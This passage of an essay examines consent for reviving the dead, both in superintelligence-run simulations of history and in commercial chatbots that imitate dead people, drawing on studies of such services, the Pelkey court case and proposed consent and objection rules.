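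Respecting refusals would be especially difficult in a simulation of history, where Turchin's unconscious stand-ins would have to take the refusers' places. Suppose a woman refuses and her husband doesn't. To recreate him accurately, the superintelligence would need to know what she said to him over forty years, including during arguments that nobody recorded. If it had to model her mind in detail to work this out, it might simulate her in the process. A cruder stand-in would respect her wishes but make the recreation of her husband less accurate.

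Turchin proposes splitting people who are torn about living again and reviving only the willing part. This plan would always get consent from anyone who had any doubt about refusing. Even a man who was 99% against revival would come back, and the superintelligence could report that everyone it had revived was willing.

### What chatbots of the dead can teach about consent

Companies already sell chatbots that imitate how a dead person talked, based on messages, recordings or interviews. There is no good reason to think that the person's experience continues in them. Spitale and Germani (2025), in *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, want every such program to make clear that it is a representation and not a continuation of anyone's consciousness. But the chatbots have made people think about what the dead can consent to.

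Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Beloved Afterlives*, examined the public pages of 93 services, including some for pets and some that copy living people. They found little clear information from 82 of the services about who had the authority to create the imitation, and little from the same number about how someone else could object. More than half relied on the word of whoever uploaded the material. Some services may have better safeguards that only customers see, and one researcher did most of the classifying, but a relative who objected would have trouble finding out how to complain.

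Spitale and Germani would allow a chatbot of a dead person only if that person had agreed to it while alive, the people using it had also agreed, and it used only data the person had provided for this purpose. Christopher Pelkey was shot dead in a road-rage incident in Arizona, and in 2025 his family had an AI version of him address the court, where it spoke forgivingly to the man who had shot him. Spitale and Germani object that dying might have changed how Pelkey saw things, and that no data from his life could show this. A superintelligence working from old letters would face the same problem, because a woman who wrote at thirty that she wanted to live forever may have felt differently at ninety.

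Shi and DiFranzo argue that even clear consent isn't enough, because it covers only the beginning. Michael Bommer, who was terminally ill, helped the company Eternos make an interactive version of himself, and recorded 300 phrases so that it could copy his voice. What the version says in future also depends on his wife and on the company, which may change its software. Shi and DiFranzo want services to record who authorised what, and to give relatives a way to object that includes a review and reasons for the decision. They also cite a proposal by the legal scholar Edina Harbinja and her colleagues for an enforceable "do not bot me" clause.

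Much of this would suit revival too. Someone could state now whether they would accept a simulated body, whether a reconstruction from letters would be good enough, and whether anyone may copy them, since agreeing to one revival needn't mean agreeing to many.

Some rules that make sense for a chatbot would be terrible for a conscious mind. Spitale and Germani want a dead person's heirs to be able to change, pause or permanently retire the chatbot that imitates them, and they don't want the chatbot to form new memories or develop. Under the same rules, a revived woman would be treated as her grandchildren's property and could never learn anything or change her mind. People can consent to a chatbot only before they die, but a revived woman could be asked for her consent again every day, if whoever ran her would accept a refusal.
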